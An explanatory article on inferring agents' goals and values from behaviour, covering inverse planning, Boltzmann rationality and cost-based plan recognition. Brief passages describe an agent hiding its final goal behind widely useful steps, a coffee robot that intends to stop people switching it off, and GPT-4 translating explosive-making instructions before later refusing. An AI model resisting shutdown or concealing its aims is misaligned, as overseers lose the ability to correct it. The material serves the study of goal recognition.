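# Inferring other agents' goals from their behaviour, and why the value they place on those goals is harder to infer

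## What goal recognition infers, and from what evidence

Goal recognition uses another agent's actions and surroundings to infer what it is trying to achieve. The agent may be a person, a robot or a computer program. People do this constantly, mostly without noticing, and artificial intelligence researchers have been writing programs to do it since the late 1970s. Some early programs were used in dialogue systems, which had to work out what a user wanted. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) also lists uses in tutoring systems, military and security systems, and self-driving vehicles.

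In goal recognition, the *actor* is the agent whose goal is being inferred, and the *observer* is the agent or program that infers it. A *goal* is a state of the world that the actor is trying to bring about. The cognitive scientists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum start from the same notion in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), though they add that people ascribe subtler goals to one another. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal. Inferring goals is difficult because most goals can be reached by many plans, and most actions belong to plans for several goals. Huber, Durfee and Wellman therefore concluded in *The Automated Mapping of Plans for Plan Recognition* (1994) that a single action usually does not reveal the goal behind it, while a sequence tends to, because fewer goals fit all of it.

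The word *intention* is used less consistently. In ordinary use it means a goal that the actor has settled on, usually with some plan for reaching it. In the technical literature, "intent recognition" is sometimes another name for goal recognition, as *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* (2022) notes, and sometimes an umbrella term. *Real-Time Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) groups action, plan and goal recognition under "intention recognition". Action recognition, the lowest of these levels, turns noisy sensor signals into labelled actions such as "turned left". It is a large field of its own, and goal recognition mostly starts with actions that are already labelled.

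### Which goal, and how much it is worth

An observer can ask which goal an actor is pursuing and how much that goal is worth to the actor. The first answer is a choice from a list, and the second is a quantity. The *value* of a goal is how much the actor gains by reaching it, measured by how much it would give up to get there.

A robot stands in a straight corridor, with depot A seven steps to its left and depot B three steps to its right. Each step costs 1. An observer who sees part of the robot's walk can ask which depot it is heading for, and also what reaching depot A is worth to it, meaning the largest number of steps it would walk to get there. If depot A is worth 20, the robot's *net benefit* from going there is 20 minus the 7 steps, or 13. But a robot that values depot A at 8 may well take the same seven steps as one that values it at 800.

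The research literature divides along this line too. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, contrast goal recognition, whose output is a goal or a probability for each goal, with *inverse reinforcement learning*, whose output is a reward function: a numerical score for each state or action, which the observer takes the actor to be maximising over time. The richer output has its price, since inverse reinforcement learning typically needs complete demonstrations and a known model of how actions change the world, where a goal recogniser makes do with a fragment of behaviour and a list. (The two also mix. One version of the GRAIL method learns a reward function for each candidate goal on the way to recognising goals.)

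Even infants seem to infer how much an agent values its goal. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* (2024) cites experiments by Liu and colleagues in which ten-month-olds made this inference from the steepness of the hills the agent was willing to climb.

### What it costs not to know

When several agents interact, a wrong guess about one agent's preferences can hurt all of them, including that agent. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the one-sided assurance game, in which two researchers, Row and Column, each choose to work on problem C or problem D. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff, and the second is Column's.

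| | Column works on C | Column works on D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row works on C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **Row works on D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Column prefers C whatever Row does. Choosing C gives Column 1 if Row also picks C and 0.5 if Row picks D, while choosing D gives Column 0 either way. Row cares only about working on the same problem as Column and is equally happy with either one. If Row knows Column's preferences, Row can predict that Column will choose C and choose it too, so both get 1.

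Now suppose Row does not know them, and assigns probability *p* to Column choosing C. Working on C then gives Row an average payoff of *p* − 0.1(1 − *p*), and working on D gives 1 − *p*. C is the better choice only if *p* exceeds 11/21, a little over one half, so a Row who thinks the two choices equally likely will pick D. Column picks C, so Row gets 0 and Column gets 0.5, when each could have had 1. They miss the outcome that is best for both because Row lacks a fact about Column, not because either researcher reasoned badly.

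In this game, Row only needs to know which option Column favours. It is C, and Row could probably learn this by watching what Column reads for a few days. But suppose Row is committed to D and wants to pay Column to switch. Column would be giving up 0.5 (working on C alone) for 0 (working on D together), so any payment above 0.5 succeeds and any payment below it fails. Row cannot work out that threshold just from knowing that Column prefers C.

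Row could ask, which is usually the better method when the agents' interests coincide and they can communicate, but neither condition always holds. Dafoe and colleagues note that agents with conflicting incentives may misrepresent their preferences, and that people may not be fully conscious of their own. Huber and colleagues add that even teammates may find it impossible, burdensome or risky to talk explicitly about goals. They give the example of two military scouts who take turns moving while the other keeps watch from cover, and who work out each other's plans from their movements.

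### The standard problem

Most work on goal recognition uses the same formal definition of the problem. The observer starts with a model of the environment (the possible states, the available actions, each action's effects and cost, and where the actor begins), a list of candidate goals, and a sequence of observations. *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning* (Meneguzzi and Pereira, 2021) gives this definition. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) adds a prior probability for each goal, which is how likely the observer thinks that goal is before making any observations. The answer is a probability for each goal given the observations.

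In the corridor, the model consists of eleven positions, the moves "left" and "right" at a cost of 1 each, and the robot's starting point. The candidate goals are "at A" and "at B". The observations are whichever steps the observer sees. The prior might be one half for each depot, or higher for B if old logs show that the robot nearly always goes there.

The observer's record of the actor's behaviour is normally incomplete. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), which poses the problem to language models, assumes that the observer sees only some of the actor's actions, in order, and never the state of the world. The observer then has to fill in the gaps, as in an example from Ramírez and Geffner (2009), *Plan Recognition as Planning*. An actor starts in room A of a building and may be heading for room C, I or K. The observer sees it move from A to B and later from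 F to G, but nothing in between. The observer fills the gap by assuming that the actor takes a shortest route to its goal. At least one shortest route to I includes both moves, as does at least one to K, but no shortest route to C does. The observer can therefore rule out C but can't tell whether the goal is I or K.

That method classifies each goal as possible or impossible and assumes that the actor never wastes a step, so a single detour can rule out every goal. In their 2010 paper, Ramírez and Geffner describe an actor on a grid who reaches one of six candidate goals by a path that is not optimal for any of them. The earlier method would have rejected all six. Such failures are the main practical reason for using probabilities instead.

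### From behaviour to probabilities

The probabilities come from Bayes' rule. Write *G* for a goal and *O* for the observations:

$$P(G \mid O) = \frac{P(O \mid G)\,P(G)}{\sum_{G'} P(O \mid G')\,P(G')}$$

The observer multiplies the prior probability of each candidate goal by the probability that an actor with that goal would have done what the observer saw, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the observed actions are three times as probable under one goal as under its only rival, and both goals were equally likely beforehand, the first goal has a probability of 75 per cent. If the observer already knew that the actor pursues the rival nine times out of ten, the same evidence gives the first goal a probability of 25 per cent.

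So priors can matter a great deal, yet the field makes little use of them. Meneguzzi and Pereira found that almost every method they surveyed treats all goals as equally likely at the start. The ranking then depends entirely on *P*(*O* | *G*), and to estimate it the observer needs a theory of how an actor with a given goal behaves.

The usual theory is *noisily rational choice*: the actor tends to pick better options, but not always. If *a* is one of the options open to it, then

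$$P(a) \propto \exp(\beta \times \text{net benefit of } a)$$

The number β measures the actor's consistency, or how reliably it picks the better option. With two options whose net benefits are 2 and 1, an actor with β = 0 chooses at random, one with β = 1 takes the better option 73 per cent of the time, and one with β = 5 takes it more than 99 per cent of the time. The actor's choice probabilities depend only on the gap in net benefit multiplied by β, so doubling the gap and halving β leaves its behaviour unchanged. This is one reason why value is harder to infer than the goal.

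Baker and colleagues describe a trade-off in setting β. A high β fits an actor who takes the shortest path very closely but a wandering one very badly, while a low β fits nearly any path tolerably but none particularly well. They call the procedure *inverse planning*. The observer works out how a planning agent would act under each goal, then infers the goal from the observed actions. When the options are whole plans for a given goal, the rule makes lower-cost plans more probable than higher-cost ones, and *P*(*O* | *G*) is the total probability of the plans that include the observed actions. Ramírez and Geffner approximate this probability from the difference between two plan costs.

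The exponential rule, called Boltzmann rationality after a formula in physics, is used partly for convenience. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) also argues that it is the only consistent choice rule if the actor's preferences obey the standard axioms of expected utility, better options are more likely to be chosen, and the odds between any two options don't depend on what else is available.

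The last condition is the doubtful one. A commuter might be equally likely to take the train or the bus, with half the buses red and half blue. If the observer lists the train, red buses and blue buses as three options of equal merit, the rule gives each a probability of one third, so the bus gets two thirds instead of one half. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* describes a variant that groups similar options, so that a new option takes probability from similar ones first. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to a different family of models, common in marketing research, in which the actor always picks the option it estimates to be best, but its estimates contain random error. The exponential rule is a reasonable default, but relying on it means making a substantive assumption about the actor.

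### From stored plans to planning on demand

In 1978 Schmidt and colleagues defined the problem as taking a sequence of an actor's actions, inferring the goal behind them, and organising them into a plan, and *Models of Intervention* (2022) quotes their wording. For the next three decades, most programs compared the observed actions with a library of plans written in advance and looked for the plans that fitted. The best-known early version, by Kautz and Allen in 1986, arranged actions in a graph, linking each to its component steps and its more specific forms, and searched for the smallest set of top-level actions that would explain everything observed. The weakness of this approach is that whoever writes the library has to anticipate the behaviour. An alternative took shape in the 2000s, with some precedent in a 1995 program by Lesh and Etzioni that worked from a model of the domain. In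 *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum inferred goals by inverting a model of rational action, and they extended the work in 2009. Also in 2009, Ramírez and Geffner, who described plan recognition as "planning in reverse", replaced the library with a description of the available actions and a list of possible goals, and used slightly modified planning programs to generate plans as needed. Their 2010 method works with unmodified planning programs. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) still adopts their formulation. The observer no longer has to write out every plan, but somebody still has to supply the list of goals.

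## Listing the candidate goals and telling ends from means

Before an observer can compare candidate goals, someone has to list them and decide what kind of actor to expect. *What's the Context?* (Masters and Vered, 2021) reviews planning-based research on goal recognition and identifies 20 common assumptions, which often go unstated. When a paper doesn't specify, the default is usually the simplest case, in which only the actor changes the world, the result of every action is certain, and the actor either doesn't know that anyone is watching or doesn't care. Five of the defaults have an especially direct effect on which goal the observer judges most likely.

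### Five assumptions about the actor

By default, the observer assumes that the actor has one goal and keeps it. Suppose the robot in the corridor chooses each step by the noisily rational rule with β = 1. A step towards its depot leaves it with two fewer steps to walk than a step away would, so it goes the right way 88 per cent of the time, and each step the observer sees multiplies the odds on the depot it leads towards by about 7.4. If the robot takes two steps towards B, discovers that B is full, and takes two steps back towards A, the observer rates the depots as equally likely, because it gives the old steps as much weight as the new ones. A similar error occurs when the robot has to visit both depots. It goes to B first, since B is nearer, and the observer nearly rules out A just before the robot sets off for it. In 2005 Baker and colleagues were already modelling actors who change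 their goals, but Masters and Vered found little sign that others had taken this up.

The observer also usually assumes that the actor shares its model of the world, including the facts, available actions and action costs. This makes recognition simple, because the observer can work out which goal would lead it to act the same way. When the assumption is false, the observer mistakes a difference in knowledge for a difference in goals. For example, a robot that wants to reach depot B and wrongly believes it is at the left end of the corridor will walk left. An observer who assumes the robot knows that depot A is there will conclude that it wants A.

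Rabkina, Kathnaraju and colleagues (2020), in *Recognizing the Goals of Uninspectable Agents*, measured a cost of this kind in the video game Minecraft, where a computer-controlled character pursued goals such as making bread or obtaining beef. A planner-based recogniser identified the goal every time when it had the character's own planning model and could read its plans. The researchers then restricted it to what an onlooker could see, for example that the character was walking in some direction but not what it was walking towards. With a model that still included those hidden details, the recogniser was right 30 per cent of the time. With a model that left them out, it was right 63 per cent of the time. Only the model differed between these two runs, so the mismatch alone cut accuracy by half. (A recogniser that learned from examples stayed near 90 per cent throughout, but it needed training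 data.)

Most observers assume a cost-sensitive actor, one who tends to prefer lower-cost plans. Masters and Vered point out that observers normally apply their own costs, so an actor who does the best thing by its own costs can look irrational. If a driver takes a longer route to avoid toll roads, an observer who counts only minutes starts to favour destinations along the detour. If the actor doesn't care about cost at all, like a tourist out for a stroll, the route carries very little information about the destination, but the observer still treats every turn as purposeful.

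Equal priors give a rare goal as much credit as a common one, so a single step to the left makes the observer fairly confident of A even if the robot nearly always goes to B. Masters and Vered add that papers often leave it unclear whether the priors are equal only at the start or stay frozen as observations come in, and the two procedures can give different answers. (Priors can also conceal assumptions about what each goal is worth to the actor.)

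Finally, the default world contains a single actor. If the robot steps left to let a cart pass, an observer whose model has no carts treats the step as movement towards A.

### When the true goal is not on the list

In each of those cases, the right goal is among the candidates. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) notes that the standard definition of the problem assumes that some goal on the list explains the observations. Recent work mostly keeps this assumption. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* defines the true goal as one of the candidates, and Elhadad and colleagues call a closed, known list the standard formulation and leave unlisted goals to future work. Tests limited to such problems don't show how a recogniser performs when the true goal is missing from the list.

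Outside the laboratory, the observer will meet agents whose goal isn't on its list, and Bayes' rule doesn't detect this. The rule rescales the probabilities of the listed goals to add up to one, however badly all of them fit. Suppose the robot isn't going to either depot but is cleaning the floor around its starting point. It takes eight steps, four in each direction, and the observer ends up with 50 per cent for A and 50 per cent for B. That looks like ordinary uncertainty between two depots. If the observer stops watching after two steps, both to the right, it will be 98 per cent sure of B.

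The observer can spot the problem by looking at the probabilities before rescaling them. With β = 1, a robot heading for either depot would produce those eight steps with a probability of about 0.00012. A robot that tossed a coin at every step would produce them with a probability of 1/256, or about 0.0039, which is 32 times higher. When coin-tossing explains the behaviour much better than any candidate goal does, the list is probably missing a goal.

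An observer can build this comparison into the calculation by adding an "other" hypothesis, under which the actor is doing something unlisted and every step is equally likely. Say the observer gives "other" a prior probability of 10 per cent and splits the rest evenly between the depots. After the eight steps,

$$P(\text{other} \mid O) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.0039}{0.1 \times 0.0039 + 0.9 \times 0.00012} \approx 0.78$$

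The extra hypothesis, "other", does little harm when the list is complete. If the robot instead walks three steps straight to B, the probability of "other" falls to 4 per cent and that of B rises to 96. When "other" is probable, the observer has reason to distrust the list but still doesn't know what the robot is doing.

Another way to get the same effect is to estimate β together with the person's objective, instead of fixing β in advance. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) do this in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, observing that the usual methods look for the correct hypothesis without checking whether any of the hypotheses is correct. If only a β near zero fits under every candidate objective, the person's behaviour looks random whichever objective the robot assumes, and the robot can stop and ask, or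 ignore the input.

In one example, a robot arm learns from demonstrations how to move a cup from a shelf to a table. Its list of candidate concerns is moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. When a person gave a slightly shaky demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the robot identified the right concern with a fairly high β. It was then given a flawless simulated demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, which was not on the list. Its belief stayed spread almost evenly over all the candidates at the lowest values of β, meaning that the robot treated the flawless demonstration as more random than the shaky one.

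*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) used the idea to steer a simulated drone around recordings of real people walking. In one set of recordings, people walked to two places on the drone's list of goals and then back to their starting point, which was not on the list. Their movement on that last leg looked irrational given the listed goals, so the drone's estimate of β dropped and its predictions of where they would go spread out. The drone reached its destination several seconds faster than drones with a fixed high or low β, while keeping a similar distance from the walkers.

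In another set, the drone knew where the walkers were going but not that coffee had spilled on the floor. The walkers stepped around the spill, and β dropped again. This time the list of goals was right, but the shared model was wrong. A low β can therefore mean a missing goal, a missing fact about the world, or an actor who really is erratic, and the observer can't tell which from β alone.

β also does not always drop when it should. If the robot in the corridor is heading for an unlisted charging point two steps to its right, both of its steps fit depot B perfectly, and neither "other" nor a low β will reveal the error until the robot stops short. Bobu and colleagues note that a robot using their own method can likewise mistake a missing objective for slight noise. A longer list makes this mistake more likely, because it more often contains a candidate that fits by accident. They suggest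 gathering much more input, until no single candidate can explain all of it.

### Writing the list while watching

An observer could instead add candidate goals to its list as it watches. People seem to do this easily, and *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) studied how. In the study, 100 people watched animations of someone stacking lettered blocks to spell a word, and guessed the word as the tower grew. It could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which left between 145 and 807 possibilities depending on the round.

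Their program proposes words that would complete the letters already stacked, then uses inverse planning to discard words that make the actions look foolish. If the actor has put "i" on top of "n" and "k", the program may propose "pink". If the actor then puts "t" on top of "p", "pink" becomes unlikely, since spelling it would now require taking the "t" off again. The best-fitting version kept only two hypotheses at a time, which is more practical than tracking hundreds of words. Its guesses overlapped with people's by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.31 for an exact calculation over every possible word. The margin is small, and two groups of people overlapped by 0.44, so the program is at best a partial account of what people do.

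Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, used a language model to propose goals for a person cooking with a robot's help. The model suggests dishes that fit what the person has said and done, then adds and removes dishes as the cooking goes on. Someone who asks for a sweet, healthy breakfast and fetches oats and fruit might be making oatmeal or a parfait, so the robot can ask whether they want something warm or chilled. It asks only when it is uncertain enough to justify interrupting, and that threshold is highest just after it has asked a question. In their tests, this method gave steadier predictions and made fewer mistakes than using only words or only actions.

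Both methods propose goals based on the steps the actor has already taken, which is a weakness when those steps are only means to something else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed some rounds as "garden paths", in which the first few moves suggest one plausible word but are steps toward another. People tended to stick with the wrong words.

### Final goals behind shared steps

An actor pursues an *intermediate goal* as a means to something else, and a *final goal* for its own sake. Someone who takes out a loan, rents a unit and hires an electrician is probably setting up a workshop, but those steps don't show whether they plan to build furniture or repair bicycles.

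There is a general argument that this is the normal situation. Some intermediate goals, such as getting money, energy or computing power, are useful for almost any final goal. These are usually called *convergent instrumental goals*. Seeing an actor pursue one of them reveals little about its final goal. Knowing which resource it collects doesn't help much either, because it can often exchange one resource for another later. If most of the work towards an ambitious final goal consists of such widely useful steps, an actor can do most of that work before its behaviour differs from that of actors with quite different aims. This can happen even if the actor isn't trying to hide its goal, though it would also help an actor that was.

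The part about shared steps follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose depot A holds a battery that the robot wants for either inspecting the roof or guarding the gate, and the robot walks seven steps to the left. With β = 1 and equal priors, the odds that its intermediate goal was A rather than B are now more than a million to one. The odds between the two final goals, roof and gate, haven't changed, because both made those seven steps equally probable.

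The claim that such steps make up *most* of the work is much less secure, because it rests on intuition rather than measurement, and the share surely differs from goal to goal. In practice, observers can also learn something about the final goal from shared steps. A robot that takes a heavy battery when a light one was closer probably has a long job ahead, and a robot that fetches any battery at all is unlikely to be shutting down for the night. An actor who sticks to all-purpose preparations may also reach the goal later, since many goals need special preparations too. And because the roof and the gate are in different places, an observer who has time to wait will find out which one the actor is heading for. The argument is strongest when the observer has to act early and the actor is gathering something easily exchanged, like money, but it does not establish that final goals stay hidden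 in general.

### Would the actor still do it?

When two explanations fit the observed behaviour equally well, an observer may be able to tell them apart by changing the situation and watching again. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, base a definition of intention on this idea. Roughly, an actor intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that other action just as good for the actor.

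In their example, Alice waters her plants and the plants grow. To put numbers on it, say that growth is worth 10 to her and watering costs her 2. Watering gives her 8 and not watering gives her 0, so she waters. Now suppose the plants are certain to grow anyway. Not watering gives her 10, which beats 8, so she puts the can away. Growth was therefore something she intended. Watering also wets the path, which she doesn't care about. If the path were certain to get wet anyway, not watering would still give her 0, and she would carry on watering. The wet path is a side effect. (The test gives the same answers if growth is worth 3 to her or 3,000.)

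An agent can foresee a serious side effect without intending it. Ward and colleagues describe Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Bob would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it. He did intend to get the money, because he would leave the garage standing if the insurer were going to pay him anyway.

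The simple version of the test fails when an actor has several reasons. Suppose Alice gives to charity because it helps people, impresses her friends and lowers her taxes. If each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5, donating gives her a net 7. If the people were certain to get help anyway, keeping her money would give her only 4. She would still donate, so under the test, helping people would wrongly count as a side effect. Ward and colleagues instead look for the smallest *sets* of outcomes that would change the decision if they were certain to happen anyway. If any two of the benefits were certain, keeping the money would give her 8 and she would stop donating. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so she intends all three. She also gets the charity's newsletter, but it belongs to none of the smallest sets, so it is still a side effect.

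Means count as intended under this definition. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and to run the espresso machine, because it would skip either step if that step's result were certain without it. It also intends to stop people from switching it off before the coffee arrives. The test separates intended outcomes from side effects, but it has to be applied twice to separate ends from means. The robot still makes coffee if the beans are already there, but it doesn't get beans if the coffee is already there, which shows that the beans were for the coffee. The observer still has to think of coffee as a possible end, so omitting a candidate goal is as harmful here as it was before.

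Ward and colleagues apply the test to programs trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One program was trained with the coin always at the far right end. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of it, which made getting the coin certain, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason, on its own, for its behaviour. Another program, trained with coins in many places, did change course. Researchers could not have found this difference by watching the two programs play with the coin at the far end.

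Ward and colleagues prove that watching for changes in an actor's behaviour gives the same answer as inspecting its beliefs and values, provided the actor always chooses the best option and changes its behaviour only when it strictly gains by doing so. Real actors fall short of this because they persist out of habit and change course by accident. The observer must also share the actor's beliefs about cause and effect, and make the outcome certain without changing anything else the actor cares about.

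That last condition is hard to meet with language models, because changing the situation usually means changing the text of the request. When Ward and colleagues told GPT-4, a model from 2023, to get a user to say "banana", it dropped hints until the user said the word, and kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead. This behaviour fits the test well. GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making an explosive when asked, but refused when the researchers added that the user already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the change means GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make the explosive. But the added sentence also named the explosive in plain English, which may have alerted GPT-4 to what it was translating or led it to give more weight to avoiding harm.

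## Scoring each goal by what the observed actions would cost

For each candidate goal, the observer needs *P*(*O* | *G*), the probability of the observed actions given that goal. Usually, far too many plans contain those actions to add up their probabilities. Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method uses only two plans for each goal, and an ordinary planning program can find both.

### Two plans for each goal

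The first is the cheapest plan that reaches the goal and includes the observed actions in the order in which they happened, with anything else in between. Call its cost *c*(*G*, *O*). The second is the cheapest plan that reaches the goal *without* including that whole sequence, and its cost is *c*(*G*, ¬*O*). What matters is the difference between them:

$$\Delta(G, O) = c(G, O) - c(G, \neg O)$$

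The likelihood follows from it:

$$P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\beta\,\Delta(G, O))}$$

If the two plans cost the same, the likelihood is one half. It falls towards zero as the observed actions become a bigger detour on the way to the goal, and rises above one half if avoiding them would cost more. If no plan reaches the goal without them, the cost of avoiding them is infinite and the likelihood is one. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to combine the likelihoods with the priors.

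Ordinary planners have no built-in way to require or forbid a sequence of actions, so Ramírez and Geffner write the requirement into the description of the world. They add one marker for each observed action. The first action switches on its marker, and each later action switches on its own only if the previous marker is already on. The last marker is on at the end of a plan exactly when the plan contains the whole sequence in order. Each goal then gives two ordinary planning problems, reaching it with the last marker on and reaching it with the last marker off, so a list of 20 goals produces 40 problems.

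Their main example is the grid walker whose path is not optimal for any of the six candidate goals. The walker starts in the middle of the bottom row of an 11-by-11 grid, where a straight move costs 1 and a diagonal move costs √2 (about 1.41). After six steps, the lowest-cost route to goal A that includes those steps costs 7 + 3√2, or about 11.24, while the lowest-cost route that doesn't include them costs 1 + 5√2, or about 8.07. The difference is 3.17, so with β = 1 the likelihood for A is 1/(1 + *e*^3.17), or about 0.04. For goal C the difference is only 0.83, which gives a likelihood of about 0.30. The walker has strayed from the best route to either goal, but much further from the best route to A. If the two goals had equal priors, C is now between seven and eight times as probable as A.

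The walker's actual goal is E. Goals A, B and C score best for the first three steps, C and D score best after the seventh, and E alone scores best only after the eleventh. The method never rules out E, but it can't rank E first while the walker's steps fit other goals better.

### The two assumptions

The formula assumes noisily rational choice among whole plans, which an actor who plans badly will violate.

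The other assumption is that only two plans are probable enough to matter, the best one that includes the observations and the best one that doesn't. Suppose a goal has four plans of equal cost, and only one includes what the observer saw. An actor choosing among the four with equal probability would produce those observations a quarter of the time, but the formula gives one half. Ramírez and Geffner point this out, and consider the shortcut reasonable when lower-cost plans are much more probable than higher-cost ones and there are no ties for the best plan.

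Ties between goals are common on a map. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) describes a grid with two shortest paths to one goal and 3,003 to another, and an actor whose observed steps lie on a shortest path to each. Those steps are much stronger evidence for the first goal, because an actor heading for the second would have had thousands of other equally short paths to choose from. The formula still gives both goals a difference of zero, so it cannot distinguish them.

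### Planner speed against accuracy

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method in six settings, including parcel delivery, meal preparation and a hacker attacking a set of servers. In one of these, Block Words, an actor stacks six lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. The researchers ran each test with an optimal planner, which guarantees a lowest-cost plan, a planner that keeps improving its plan for up to four minutes, and a greedy planner that stops at the first plan it finds. Each row of the table averages results over 15 problems. The last three columns show how often the true word was among those ranked first.

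| Share of actions seen | Words tied for first (optimal planner) | Optimal planner | Four-minute planner | Greedy planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| 30% | 3.25 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 2.23 | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| 70% | 1.27 | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| 100% | 1.13 | 100% | 100% | 73% |

The plans were 10 to 12 actions long, so an observer who sees 10 per cent of a plan sees about one action. With the optimal planner, that action narrows the 20 possible words to six, and the correct word is always among them. Seeing half the actions narrows the list to about two.

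The optimal planner needed between 20 and 35 minutes per problem, though, and the greedy planner needed 53 seconds. The greedy planner's answers were poor even when it had every action. This is probably because the method subtracts one plan's cost from another's. The goals often differ by only a move or two, so a plan that works but is two moves longer than necessary, on either side of the subtraction, can change which goal comes first.

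Other settings were easier. With 15 possible combinations of attacks on the servers, the greedy planner always ranked the true goal first or tied for first in under six seconds, while the optimal planner took up to three minutes. However, the actors in these tests were fairly easy to interpret. In four of the six settings, the hidden actor followed an optimal plan, and test plans made by planning programs can have their own biases.

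### Using only the start and the present position

Most of the computing time goes on the second plan, the one that must avoid the observations. Masters and Sardina replace its cost with the cost of the cheapest plan of any kind, *c*(*G*). The result is the *extra cost* of a goal, meaning how much dearer the goal becomes if the actor must first do what it was seen to do:

$$\text{extra cost of } G = c(G, O) - c(G)$$

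They prove that this equals the original difference unless every cheapest plan for the goal includes the observed actions. In that case, the original difference is negative and the extra cost is zero. Otherwise, at least one of the cheapest plans leaves out the observed actions. That plan is also the cheapest one without them, so the two formulas agree.

The London Underground has many cases of this kind. A passenger boards a Circle Line train at Edgware Road, and the observer sees the passenger at Great Portland Street. The candidate destinations, King's Cross, Moorgate and Liverpool Street, all lie further along in the same direction, so the extra cost is zero for all three and they tie. The original formula puts King's Cross first, because a passenger going there would lose the most by travelling the other way round the circle. Masters and Sardina question whether an observer should conclude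 this, and say it depends on the application. The formula's logic is sound, since someone bound for Liverpool Street has a little more reason to take the other direction than someone bound for King's Cross, but this matters much only if passengers fairly often go the long way round.

On a map, the calculation gets simpler still. The cheapest route through the observed positions consists of the route up to the actor's present position *n*, followed by the best route from *n* to the goal. The first part costs the same whichever goal the actor has, so it cannot affect the ranking and the observer can drop it. What remains needs only the starting point *s* and the present position:

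$$\text{score of } G = c(n \to G) - c(s \to G)$$

The lower the score, the more probable the goal. The score is the distance still to go minus the distance at the outset.

The corridor example illustrates both versions. The robot starts seven steps from depot A and three from depot B, then takes three steps to the left.

| | Distance at the start | Distance now | Total walk if this is the goal | Extra cost | Score |
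|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Depot A** | 7 | 4 | 7 | 0 | −3 |
| **Depot B** | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 | +3 |

The three steps add nothing to the cost of A and 6 to the cost of B. If the likelihood of each goal is proportional to exp(−β × extra cost), then with β = 1 and equal priors the odds for A are *e*^6, or about 403 to 1. Each step to the left multiplies the odds for A by *e*^2, so updating after each step gives the same result.

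The calculation doesn't depend on what the depots are worth. Every plan for A ends at A and yields the same value there, so the value cancels out when the observer compares plans for A.

The figure of 403 depends on the choice of curve and on β. Masters and Sardina convert their scores to probabilities with the same curve that Ramírez and Geffner use, which in the corridor would give odds of *e*^3, about 20 to 1. Their theorem guarantees the same *ranking* of goals, but not the same probabilities. β matters at least as much. At β = 0.1, the exponential rule gives odds of only 1.8 to 1 for the same three steps. On their own maps, where the best routes averaged between 230 and 370 steps, Masters and Sardina found that β = 1 pushed nearly all the probabilities to 0 or 1, while β = 0.01 made the goals almost equally probable. They settled on 0.1. An observer who hasn't measured β should therefore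 trust the ranking of the goals more than the odds.

If only the ranking is needed, the single-position rule is much faster. Masters and Sardina tested both methods on 774 problems, using maps from the video game StarCraft and layouts of connected rooms. The original formula took from 17 seconds to more than three minutes per problem, at which point they stopped it. The single-position rule took between one and four seconds and picked the same top goal.

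### Where one position is enough

The single-position rule ignores the route an agent took to its current position. In Masters and Sardina's example, a traveller may cross an airport terminal several times to buy a newspaper, find a toilet and get coffee. To rank the gates the traveller might be heading for, a guard still needs to know only which door the traveller came in by and where the traveller is now. The guard could even map the most probable gate for every point in the building before anyone arrives.

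The same reasoning gives a distance within which one goal is certain to be the most probable, assuming equal priors. Let *a* be the distance from the entrance to the gate of interest, *b* the distance from the entrance to a rival gate, and *c* the distance between the gates. Somewhere on the best route between the gates, at a distance *r* from the first one, the two scores are equal:

$$r - a = (c - r) - b, \quad\text{so}\quad r = \frac{c + a - b}{2}$$

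If the entrance is 8 minutes from the gate of interest and 11 minutes from the rival, and the gates are 9 minutes apart, then *r* is 3. Anyone within three minutes' walk of the first gate is more probably heading there than to the rival. With several rivals, the guard uses the smallest *r*. The formula can't be used to rank the gates for people further away, and some of them may well be heading for the first gate too. In the corridor, *r* is 7 for depot A and 3 for depot B, so the two zones meet where the robot starts, and its first step determines which depot is more probable.

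The rule doesn't use the path, even when the path is informative. A traveller who walked straight to a spot near the gate gets the same score as one who wandered there past every other gate. The rule also predicts destinations better than routes. Masters and Sardina describe a driver travelling from Melbourne to either Sydney or Adelaide, whom the observer sees on the coast road to the east. The rule correctly ranks Sydney as more likely, but it predicts that the driver will now take the quickest way there, through inland towns. Someone who has chosen the scenic road so far will probably stay on it.

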